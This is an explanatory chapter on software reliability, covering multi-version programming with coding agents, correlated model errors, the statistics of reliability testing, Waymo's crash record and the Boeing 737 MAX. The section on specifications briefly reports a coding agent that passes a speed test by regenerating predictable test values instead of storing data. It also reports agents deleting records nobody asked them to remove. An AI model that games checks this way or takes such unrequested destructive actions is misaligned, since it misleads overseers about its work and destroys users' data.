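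Two versions of a program can also detect failures, even though they can't outvote them. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, in which two different programs run side by side and the system disconnects if they disagree for long enough. In a Swedish railway system, disagreement turns the signals red. An average pair of the students' programs would have failed together on only about 13 inputs in a million, but would have disagreed on nearly 1,400. This arrangement therefore suits systems that can stop safely, or a shop that can send disputed refunds to a clerk.

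### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped invent multi-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that students had written the programs casually, that the problem was too small and that 200 tests were too few. They believed a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson point out that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates had been published. The 200 tests were only an entry check, done after the students had tested their own programs. The critics' programs were also small, and the 64-page specification for them prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. One participant with more than ten years of professional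 experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a student who had no such experience.

The critics also cited their own experiment, in which they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson reply that this does not measure independence, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A group led by Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, provided more persuasive evidence. They tested 20 programs developed through a process much like the critics' own and also rejected independence. The average failure rate was 0.006 for one program and 0.0002 for a vote of three.

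The criticism about size is still fair, because neither experiment shows how strongly failures correlate in large commercial systems. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they studied and did not claim that voting is useless.

### The same specification for coding agents

Cost was another reason few projects used several versions, but AI has made extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations. Each configuration wrote one program, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 entry tests.

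| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed, if independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more actually failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures in a million, one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures in a million, vote of three | about 37 | 131 |

The agents wrote better programs than the students, but voting improved them much less because many of the programs shared a single mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, the circle through them is far too large. The published figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs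 failing on the same 419 inputs. A vote among three programs would then fail on all 419 if at least two of the three were among those 18.

The data imply that a vote among three of the agents' programs failed, on average, more than 400 times as often as independence would predict, compared with 34 times for the students' programs. Counting the inputs on which at least two programs failed makes the agents look more independent than the students, with about four times the expected number for the agents and ten times for the students, because each input counts only once, whether two programs fail on it or 18.

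One very bad program also accounts for most of the drop from 387 failures to 131. It failed 10,469 times, but the other two programs in a vote could usually overrule it. Without it, the average is about 173 failures for one program and roughly 136 for a vote of three. The share of systems with no observed failures rises from 56% for single programs to 68% for votes of three (11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios). Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that this kind of voting is useful. The results show that voting protects against an unusually bad program, but it offers little protection against a mistake that many agents make.

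Changing the programming language did not remove that mistake. Two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs in each language. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

### Which differences help

One specification can't show how common such clusters are. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems, 12 models, five languages and three styles of prompt. The researchers left out problems that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed, and kept only programs that passed three basic tests. On average, a single program passed every remaining test 88% of the time. Voting among three programs raised this to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%.

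For each kind of group, the researchers also calculated the actual gain as a share of the gain that would have been possible if failures were independent. The table gives this share for votes of five.

| What the five programs have in common or vary | Same for all five | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.42 | 0.44 |

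Using different models helps most, and rewording the prompt makes little difference. The choice of models also matters. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible gain.

Programs that fail on different tests can still share a fault. In one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of test failures, but most made the same error. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the grid's values were arranged. A tester who saw only the failure patterns would have overestimated how much the programs differed.

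No combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 98% alone and 97% in its best combination. Correlated failures could explain this, but so could weak versions outvoting a strong one, which can happen even when failures are independent. For example, if one version fails 1% of the time and two others each fail 10% of the time, the majority fails about 1.2% of the time. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure the best single model before they pay for several.

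### Models that give the same wrong answer

Models also share errors when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

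Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did accurate models from different companies. This is a problem for anyone hoping to combine the best models. The agreement doesn't prove that the models learned their mistakes from a common source, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, and a mistake in the answer key would make good models appear to share an error.

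Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in code, where stronger models' failures were less correlated. Their study measured whether two programs fail the same tests more often than their failure counts would predict, while the other study measured whether two models that are both wrong choose the same answer. The weaker models in the code study also shared simple faults, such as slow algorithms, that the strongest models avoided. Neither result shows how the newest models' errors correlate on other kinds of tasks, so a developer has to measure that directly.

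Majority voting corrects fewer errors when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

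Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, but this is true only in comparison with the best model. The 15 models average about 75% accuracy, so voting would help someone who did not know which model to trust. Fifteen models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have had a correct majority about 98% of the time, far more often than these models did.

Adding more models to a group cannot eliminate the errors they share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) treats each model's performance on a true-or-false question as a mixture of a difficulty that all models share and luck that is separate for each. Combining many models averages out the luck but leaves the difficulty. If every model has error rate e and the shared part gives each pair a correlation of ρ, the group's error rate cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ),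 however many models are combined, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models with a 10% error rate, this floor is about 3.5% if the correlation is 0.5 and about 0.5% if it is 0.25. Real models differ in accuracy and correlation, so these figures are only a guide, but they show why adding a less accurate model with different errors can improve a group more than adding another copy of the best one.

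### An author and a reviewer

Many teams use a second model to review the work of the first. The reviewer has to notice a flaw rather than produce the right answer, as it would in voting, but shared errors weaken both methods in the same way. Kim, Garg and colleagues marked models' answers using another model's answers as the key. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, because the judge marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

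*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning to this arrangement. Let b(x) be the probability that the author makes a flaw in task x, and t(x) the probability that the reviewer misses it. Averaged over tasks, the probability that the author makes a flaw and the reviewer misses it is E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t). If the reviewer tends to miss flaws in the same tasks where the author tends to make them, the covariance is positive and more flaws get through than the product of the average rates would predict.

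The coincident-failure ratio measures how strongly an author's and a reviewer's failures are linked. It is the share of code changes in which a flaw gets past review, divided by the product of the author's flaw rate and the reviewer's miss rate. The miss rate must be measured on flaws planted by someone other than the author. Suppose an author makes a flaw in 10% of changes and the reviewer misses 20% of planted flaws. If their failures were independent, 2% of changes would contain a flaw that gets past review. If the true figure is 6%, the ratio is 3, and the reviewer misses 60% of the author's own flaws. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio below 1 means the reviewer is better at finding this author's flaws than planted ones.

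The measurement depends on how closely the planted flaws resemble real ones. If they are more obvious, the ratio will exceed 1 even for an independent reviewer. One way to check is to give the same real flaws to reviewers based on several models and see whether the reviewer based on the author's own model misses more than the others. Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each type of flaw and a new measurement after every model update. The paper describes a way to test a reviewer but reports no experiment, so it gives no evidence of how reviewers usually perform.

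Human reviewers may not be independent of the agent either. A clerk who reads the agent's explanation before checking a refund may adopt its assumptions, so Ghanem suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's.

### Checks that work differently

A type checker rejects code that mixes incompatible kinds of data by applying a fixed rule, not by judging whether the code looks right. If a shop defines dollars and cents as separate types, the checker will reject any program that adds one to the other, however natural the mistake seems to a language model. In the formula for author and reviewer, t(x) is zero for every such flaw. Because t(x) doesn't vary across these flaws, its covariance with any other quantity is zero, so it doesn't matter which of them the author tends to make.

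The checker misses every flaw that its rules do not cover, so t(x) is always one for those flaws. It will accept a program that refunds the wrong customer as long as the types match. Ghanem says the weakness of such tools is their coverage, not their independence. A second model can comment on any kind of flaw but may miss the same ones as the author. A type checker and a second model are therefore more useful together than two models or two type checkers would be.

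Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, extends the same advantage to much more complex properties. A proof could show that no sequence of requests leads the refund program to pay more than the original price. The language model that wrote the program can also write the proof, because a separate checker accepts only valid steps. But the proof covers only the stated property, and it relies on assumptions about the compiler and the hardware.

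Tests fall in between, because a computer runs them mechanically but somebody has to decide what the right result is. If the model that wrote the refund program also writes its tests, and wrongly treats delivery charges as non-refundable in both, the program will pass the tests despite the mistake. Expected results from the shop's accountant, or from past refunds that a clerk has checked, would expose it.

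## How much testing a high reliability claim needs

Suppose the shop checks its refund program against the accountant's figures for 3,000 orders and finds no mistakes. That is good evidence that the program fails less than once in 1,000 orders, but almost no evidence about whether it fails less than once in a million. Showing each extra nine of reliability takes ten times as much testing.

### The rule of three

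If a system fails on each task with probability p, independently of the others, it completes n tasks without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is close to e^(−np), which equals 5% when np is about 3. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore have less than a 5% chance of completing n tasks without a failure. So after n tasks without a failure, one can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

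| Claim | Clean evidence for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence | Time needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 tasks | 4,600 tasks | 3 days at 1,000 tasks a day |
| One failure in a million tasks | 3 million tasks | 4.6 million tasks | 8 years at 1,000 tasks a day |
| One failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours | About 340,000 years for one copy |

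One failure during the tests raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a claim of one failure in 1,000 then needs about 4,700 tests. If testers repair the fault, they cannot simply continue the count, because the earlier tests were run on a different version of the program.

A program also has to be much more reliable than the claim to have a good chance of passing the test. One that fails once in 3,000 tasks has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance. A company that wants to demonstrate a failure rate of one in 1,000 therefore needs a program roughly ten times as reliable as that. The company also can't keep repeating the test until the program passes, since even a bad program will pass eventually. The same arithmetic is partly why METR does not publish a 99% time horizon.

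### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), is the classic statement of the problem. It considers a flight system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, or about one in ten billion per hour. At that failure rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and Butler and Finelli note that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

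One possible shortcut is a reliability growth model, which uses the record of past repairs to predict how reliable a program will become. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, and the fitted trend was a drop by a factor of about four with each repair. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause a failure only once in about 100 trillion inputs, so at ten inputs a second, testers would need more than 300,000 years to find it. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time needed to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The model saves little time because testers still have to find the rarest faults. It also assumes that a trend from the first few repairs holds for all the later ones.

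The other shortcut is to vote among several versions and multiply their failure rates. Suppose three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. If shared faults made two fail together once in 10 million hours, testers who assumed independence would claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low. They could run the system for 100 years and would probably never see two versions fail together. Knight and Leveson could refute independence because their students' programs failed together often enough to observe. No practical experiment could confirm independence at the rates that aircraft need.

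Butler and Finelli acknowledge one exception to this argument. A system that acts rarely can be easy to test, because testers can run its tasks much faster than they occur in use. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall from 1.14 million years to 16 days. A protection system that acts a few times a year could therefore benefit greatly, but flight controls would not, because they handle ten or more inputs a second.

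### What a clean record predicts

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a Bayesian version of the argument in 1993. In a Bayesian analysis, the failure rate is an uncertain quantity, and evidence changes how plausible each value is. Suppose that before the test, every failure rate is equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, each rate λ keeps a weight of e^(−λt), which is the probability that a system with that rate would have produced the clean record. Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours over these weights gives a simple result:

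P(no failure in the next s hours) = t/(t + s)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a 99% chance of running for another 10 hours without failure, a 50% chance for another 1,000, and a 9% chance for another 10,000. A failure-free record therefore supports confident predictions only about much shorter periods. A fleet of 1,000 airliners might fly 75 million hours in its lifetime. By the same formula, a 99% chance of no failure in that time would require more than 7 billion failure-free hours beforehand.

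The result depends on the starting assumption, and engineers rarely start out knowing nothing. But if someone is confident of very high reliability after a short test, they must have had most of that confidence before the test.

### Conditions for using the rule

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the conditions under which these calculations are valid. The tests must have the same mix of inputs as future use, testers must notice every failure, and the probability of failure must stay constant.

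They insist that the mix must be identical, and give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on and stops the software's normal work. Records from earlier customers never include that combination, but a new customer's equipment might occasionally produce it. Conditions outside the inputs matter too. The developer of another program assured its assessors that the program did not depend on GPS, but it stopped working soon after they switched on a GPS jammer.

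The refund agent that has trouble with mixed currencies has a 55% chance of passing 3,000 tests in the shop where 1% of orders are mixed. Passing would support a claim of one failure in 1,000, but the agent fails three times that often in the shop where 30% of orders are mixed.

Repeating tests can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The most accurate agents in the Princeton study failed mostly on the same tasks each time. If a tester runs each of 300 orders ten times and the agent handles each order the same way every time, the 3,000 results contain little more information than 300 would. They support a claim of about one failure in 100 orders.

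Missed failures weaken the claim in proportion. If a reviewer notices only half of the wrong refunds, 3,000 orders with no noticed errors support a failure rate of one in 500 instead of one in 1,000. Checking can also take far longer than running the program. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test set-up that could run a control program about a million times a second on each processor core. The speed fell to 320 tests a second when a separate program also had to work out the right answers.

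Ladkin and Littlewood apply their conditions to a customer who has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system. Nobody can show that future use will match these logs, however many hours they cover, because everything the system receives between starting up and shutting down counts as one long input, and that exact sequence will probably never occur again. Taken literally, this objection would rule out statistical evidence for almost any large system. It is much weaker for software that returns to a known starting state after each task. An agent that handles refunds comes close to this only if it begins each one with an empty memory, carrying no notes from customer to customer. Randomness in a model's choice of words doesn't by itself rule out statistical evidence, as long as the overall chance of failure stays the same.

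### What a change does to earlier evidence

Companies change AI agents often. Strictly speaking, every change produces a new system with no test record, although engineers can sometimes show that some of the old evidence still applies. In ordinary code, for example, if a programmer corrects the wording of a receipt and no other code reads that text, earlier tests of the payment calculation remain relevant.

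This reasoning is harder to apply to a language model. A model update can alter any decision the agent makes. Adding a tool can affect tasks that never use it, because the harness usually adds a description of the tool to the text the model reads. Changing the prompt can also affect unrelated tasks. Even a change that leaves the model and prompt alone can matter, as when a mistake in Anthropic's clean-up code made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning. Records from before that change contained no sign of the failures that followed.

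The time between changes therefore limits how low a failure rate a company can show. Suppose the refund agent handles 100 orders a day and the shop updates it every two weeks. Even if it never fails, each version completes only 1,400 orders, enough to support a claim of at most about one failure in 470. The shop could run the agent for ten years without direct evidence that any version fails at most once in 1,000 orders.

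One remedy is to run the old and new versions on the same orders and compare their actions. If they agree on every one of n orders, they probably disagree on at most 3/n of orders overall, so the new version's failure rate can be at most that much higher than the old one's. A program can compare two refund amounts without knowing which is right, so people need to check only the disagreements. But a shop with evidence for one failure in 10,000 still needs about 30,000 comparisons to make a similar claim about the new version, and a useful update is likely to produce some disagreements.

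### Waymo's miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) is the usual source for estimates of how much testing driverless cars need. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has collected more of this kind of evidence than almost any other operator of autonomous systems.

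Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026. That is almost 275 million miles, but it does not show that Waymo has matched human drivers on deaths. The 275 million requirement applies only to a record without a single death, and one death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths and considers its mileage too low for a statistical test. The 2013 death rate also covers all American roads and vehicles, including motorcycles and heavy trucks.

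Demonstrating an improvement takes even longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that driverless cars with a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing the difference. Their main conclusion was that companies could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before releasing them to the public. Waymo's mileage does not contradict this, because the company accumulated most of it while carrying passengers.

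Injuries are common enough to measure. The table gives Waymo's comparison with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |
| Injury, between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
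| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars, averaged over those streets and years, were involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The difference is much too large to be luck, even though the counts include crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo increases the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that set off an airbag, and the reduction in those was also 82%.

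An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar overall result. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers had. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes up to June 2026. Both Austin results can be right because they cover different periods and kinds of crash.

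The 82% applies to city streets, excluding freeways, in cities with little snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figure doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful, sober driver.

It also combines many versions of the software. Waymo does not report results for each version because each would have too few miles for a useful comparison. Instead, it relies on a separate review to decide whether a new release is safe enough. Even at 5 million miles a week, a release would have to stay unchanged for more than a year to reach 275 million miles. Anyone who uses the 82% to predict the next release's safety has to assume that updates have not made the cars less safe. That is a reasonable assumption for a company that tests each release, but the crash record alone does not establish it.

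### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

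A small change in the number of requests can produce such a backlog. Suppose remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute. They can easily handle 35, but at 60 a minute the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after an hour a car at the back has to wait half an hour. This resembles the queue of expired leases that prolonged the AWS outage. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so workers might have to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

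Ordinary mileage is a poor test for this kind of failure. The 7,000 crossings are useful evidence about how one car handles a dark signal, but they all came from a single trial of how the fleet and its remote workers handle a city-wide power cut. The delays also do not appear in the injury figures unless somebody hits a stopped car. *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that regulators should now require proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

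In response, Waymo planned to update the software across its fleet, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The update may well solve the problem, but the 7,000 crossings tested the old software. Only a simulation or another large power cut can test the new version under the same conditions.

### California's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that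 the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and no car crashed. It restricted freeway driving in other states too.

The ban is compatible with the 82% reduction. The published comparison excludes freeways, and an incident without a collision would not count as a crash anyway. A problem with construction closures could have little effect even on an average that included freeways, because closures make up a small part of driving.

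Waymo had already paused freeway driving in several cities in May to improve how its cars responded to construction zones, and the department noted that the latest incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 3,000 closures while running the corrected software and enter none of them. Miles on open freeway would not count toward that total. Three cars that meet the same closure would not provide three independent trials either, because they run the same software and detect much the same cones and signs.

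### Other kinds of evidence

Simulation can supply far more trials than real use. Waymo reports that in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is direct evidence about events that are too rare to wait for. But the original crashes all involved human drivers, so they could not include hazards specific to driverless fleets, such as vehicles queuing for remote help.

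The accuracy of the simulator also limits the claim. If it leaves out something that makes the car fail on one real trip in 10,000, a billion simulated trips without a failure would not reveal the problem, and the real failure rate would still be at least one in 10,000. Simulated tests for AI agents can have mistakes too, which is why the Princeton researchers left out almost half of τ-bench's airline tasks. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation and other new methods, but expect uncertainty to remain.

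Near misses and minor accidents provide evidence sooner because they happen more often. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers have about 70 reported injuries for every death, so a test without injuries needs to cover only 3.9 million miles, compared with 275 million for a test without deaths. However, it is difficult to convert an injury rate into a death rate. If driverless cars had the same ratio of injuries to deaths as human drivers, 82% fewer injury crashes would imply about 82% fewer deaths. Waymo's larger reduction in serious injuries suggests that its cars may have fewer deaths per injury than human drivers, but a change in software could alter that ratio. Near misses are more dependable as warnings than as estimates of the death rate. California, for example, acted on construction-zone entries without needing to know how many lead to a death.

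Testers can also strengthen a reliability claim efficiently by creating rare conditions deliberately. Suppose one refund order in 10,000 arrives while the payment service is down. A tester would have to process about 3 million ordinary orders to see 300 such cases, but could switch off a test copy of the service and run 300 in an afternoon. If the agent handles all 300 correctly, it probably fails on no more than 1% of such orders, which would add at most one failure per million orders to its overall rate.

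It works only for conditions that someone has thought of. The rule of three can give an upper bound on how often other conditions occur. If a tester sorts 30,000 real orders and every one fits a type on the list, unlisted types probably make up no more than one order in 10,000. Without further evidence, the tester has to assume that the agent could fail on all of those, so the claim for the whole system can't be better than one failure in 10,000 orders.

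Some programs have few enough possible inputs to test every one, which avoids the need for statistics. Ashmore gives the example of a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off settings. It has about 134 million possible inputs, and a 32-core computer could test them all within a day. A rule that blocks refunds above a fixed limit might also have few enough inputs to test completely, but an agent that reads customers' letters has far too many.

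### Evidence from before the test

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on an engineering mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock's calculation is based only on how far a car has driven without an accident. Anyone building such a car would take many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had.

Confidence gained before testing can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose that careful design and review, perhaps including a proof of some parts, make engineers 90% sure that a system fails only once in a million tasks. They see a 10% chance that they overlooked something and that it fails once in 1,000. If the system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, they can be more than 99% sure that it has the lower failure rate, because a system with the higher rate would have had only a 5% chance of passing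 them all.

But the tests have only ruled out the bad system. A system that fails once in 100,000 tasks would pass 3,000 tests 97% of the time, so the results hardly distinguish it from one that fails once in a million. The engineers left this possibility out at the start, and the tests cannot show that they were wrong to do so. Confidence in the stricter figure still comes almost entirely from the design evidence, and it is only as good as that evidence. According to the post, the simple calculation is still useful because it shows how inadequate the evidence for some claims of great safety is, even under the best possible conditions.

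### When a modest claim is enough

Many applications do not need a failure rate as low as one in a million, and an approximate figure can still improve a design. Ashmore describes a system that fails if part C fails, or if software A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B fails at a rate of 10⁻² and C at 10⁻⁵. Engineers who assume that the software practically never fails will concentrate on C. But if they can justify claiming no better than 10⁻² for the software, and its failures are independent of B's, then A and B will both fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as C. The engineers should then improve A or B first. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is enough for that decision.

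A modest reliability claim is also practical for the refund shop. If a clerk needs two minutes to check an order, 3,000 checks take 100 hours. With one wrong refund in 1,000 orders and an average error of $50, mistakes cost about five cents an order, and the clerk can correct many of them.

The same failure rate is less acceptable when an agent does more work or can do more damage. At a million orders a day, one failure in 1,000 means 1,000 wrong refunds daily. If the agent can also delete the order database, a single failure could cost more than all the wrong refunds. To show that the agent deletes the database less than once in a million orders, the shop would need 3 million tests without a deletion, or 100,000 hours of the clerk's time if every result needs the same two-minute check. It would be much cheaper to remove the agent's permission to delete the database.

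## Specifications and assumptions that turn out wrong

The refund agent can't destroy the order database if it has no permission to delete anything, but the shop will eventually need to remove some data. Suppose the manager restores the permission for an afternoon and writes, "Clear out the old records." Somebody has to decide which records the agent should keep before tests can measure how often it wrongly deletes one.

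### Meeting a specification and having the right one

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification describes what people need. If a shop's specification calls for deleting every order older than seven years, a program that does so can pass verification. The specification is still wrong if the tax office requires the shop to keep records for ten years.

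The manager's instruction is also a specification, and it leaves at least eight points open:

- how old a record must be
- whether its age runs from the purchase or from the last activity, such as a refund
- whether "records" includes customer accounts and payment logs
- whether to delete the records or move them to an archive
- which exceptions apply, such as disputed orders
- whether other software, such as the fraud agent, still needs them
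- whether the backups should go too
- whether to stop if the list turns out to cover half the database

If each of the eight points had only two reasonable answers, the instruction would have 256 possible readings. An agent with a 95% chance of choosing the intended answer on each point, independently of the others, would get all eight right about 66% of the time.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which a system can pass every check and still be unacceptable. The written requirements may differ from what people want, or the conditions that the designers assumed may differ from the real world. A coding agent asked to speed up a data store made it six times faster by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing them. Nobody had written down that a data store must store what its users give it, and the researchers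 admit that they hadn't thought of it. The test conditions were also wrong, because real users store unpredictable values. Agents can also invent requirements, for example by deleting all entries older than thirty days when nobody asked for that.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify a specification as complete for a system in an open, changing world. People often recognise unacceptable behaviour more easily than they can state the rule against it, and they form some preferences only in response to events. A manager may realise that large refunds need approval only after the agent has paid its first four-figure one. Longer specifications still help, because each point the manager settles halves the number of readings in the example. The argument is also weaker for small, closed tasks, such as a rule that blocks refunds above a fixed limit.

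### The Boeing 737 MAX

Wrong assumptions about a flight-control function contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report from the US accident investigation agency, describes how it worked:

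1. While the pilots flew by hand with the wing flaps retracted, the software compared the angle of attack from one sensor with a threshold.
2. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser, a horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on their control wheels.
4. If they did so and the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

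A faulty sensor could keep reading high whatever the aircraft did, so the cycle could repeat indefinitely. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. KNKT, the Indonesian investigation agency, concluded that a repair company had probably miscalibrated the left sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right, and MCAS also activated. On both flights, the software did what its designers had specified for a high reading.

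Boeing had considered unwanted activation and rated it a "major" hazard. The FAA allows a major condition to be 10,000 times as likely as a catastrophic one, and only a catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on a single sensor. The lower rating depended on the assumption that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. Boeing made the same assumption for all its models, in line with FAA guidance.

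| Assumption about pilots | What happened in the accidents |
|---|---|
| They readily recognise an unwanted movement | The movement came along with a stall warning and alerts about disagreeing speed and altitude readings |
| They immediately remove heavy control forces by adjusting the stabiliser | The Ethiopian captain only partly countered the first movement |
| They follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser | Neither crew did so at the first movement; the Ethiopian crew apparently cut the stabiliser's power later, then restored it |

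Boeing had tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but its engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a failed sensor, so the test pilots saw none of the extra alerts. In the accidents, the pilots were in effect the backup for MCAS. The bad sensor both triggered MCAS and made the pilots less likely to respond correctly, which is a common-cause failure. Multiplying the chance of a sensor fault by the chance that a pilot mishandles a simple stabiliser problem would have given much too low an estimate of the risk.

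Other decisions in the project further weakened the assumptions. According to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries and regions, MCAS began as a fairly mild function for high-speed turns. Boeing then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. Pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and kept the rating, but the safety documents did not consistently reflect the new design. The description of MCAS also disappeared from the draft flight crew manual, so the FAA board that assessed training needs did not fully know about the function. The safety assessment relied on pilots to handle malfunctions in a system that their manual did not describe. No document that Boeing submitted to the FAA evaluated MCAS as a complete function.

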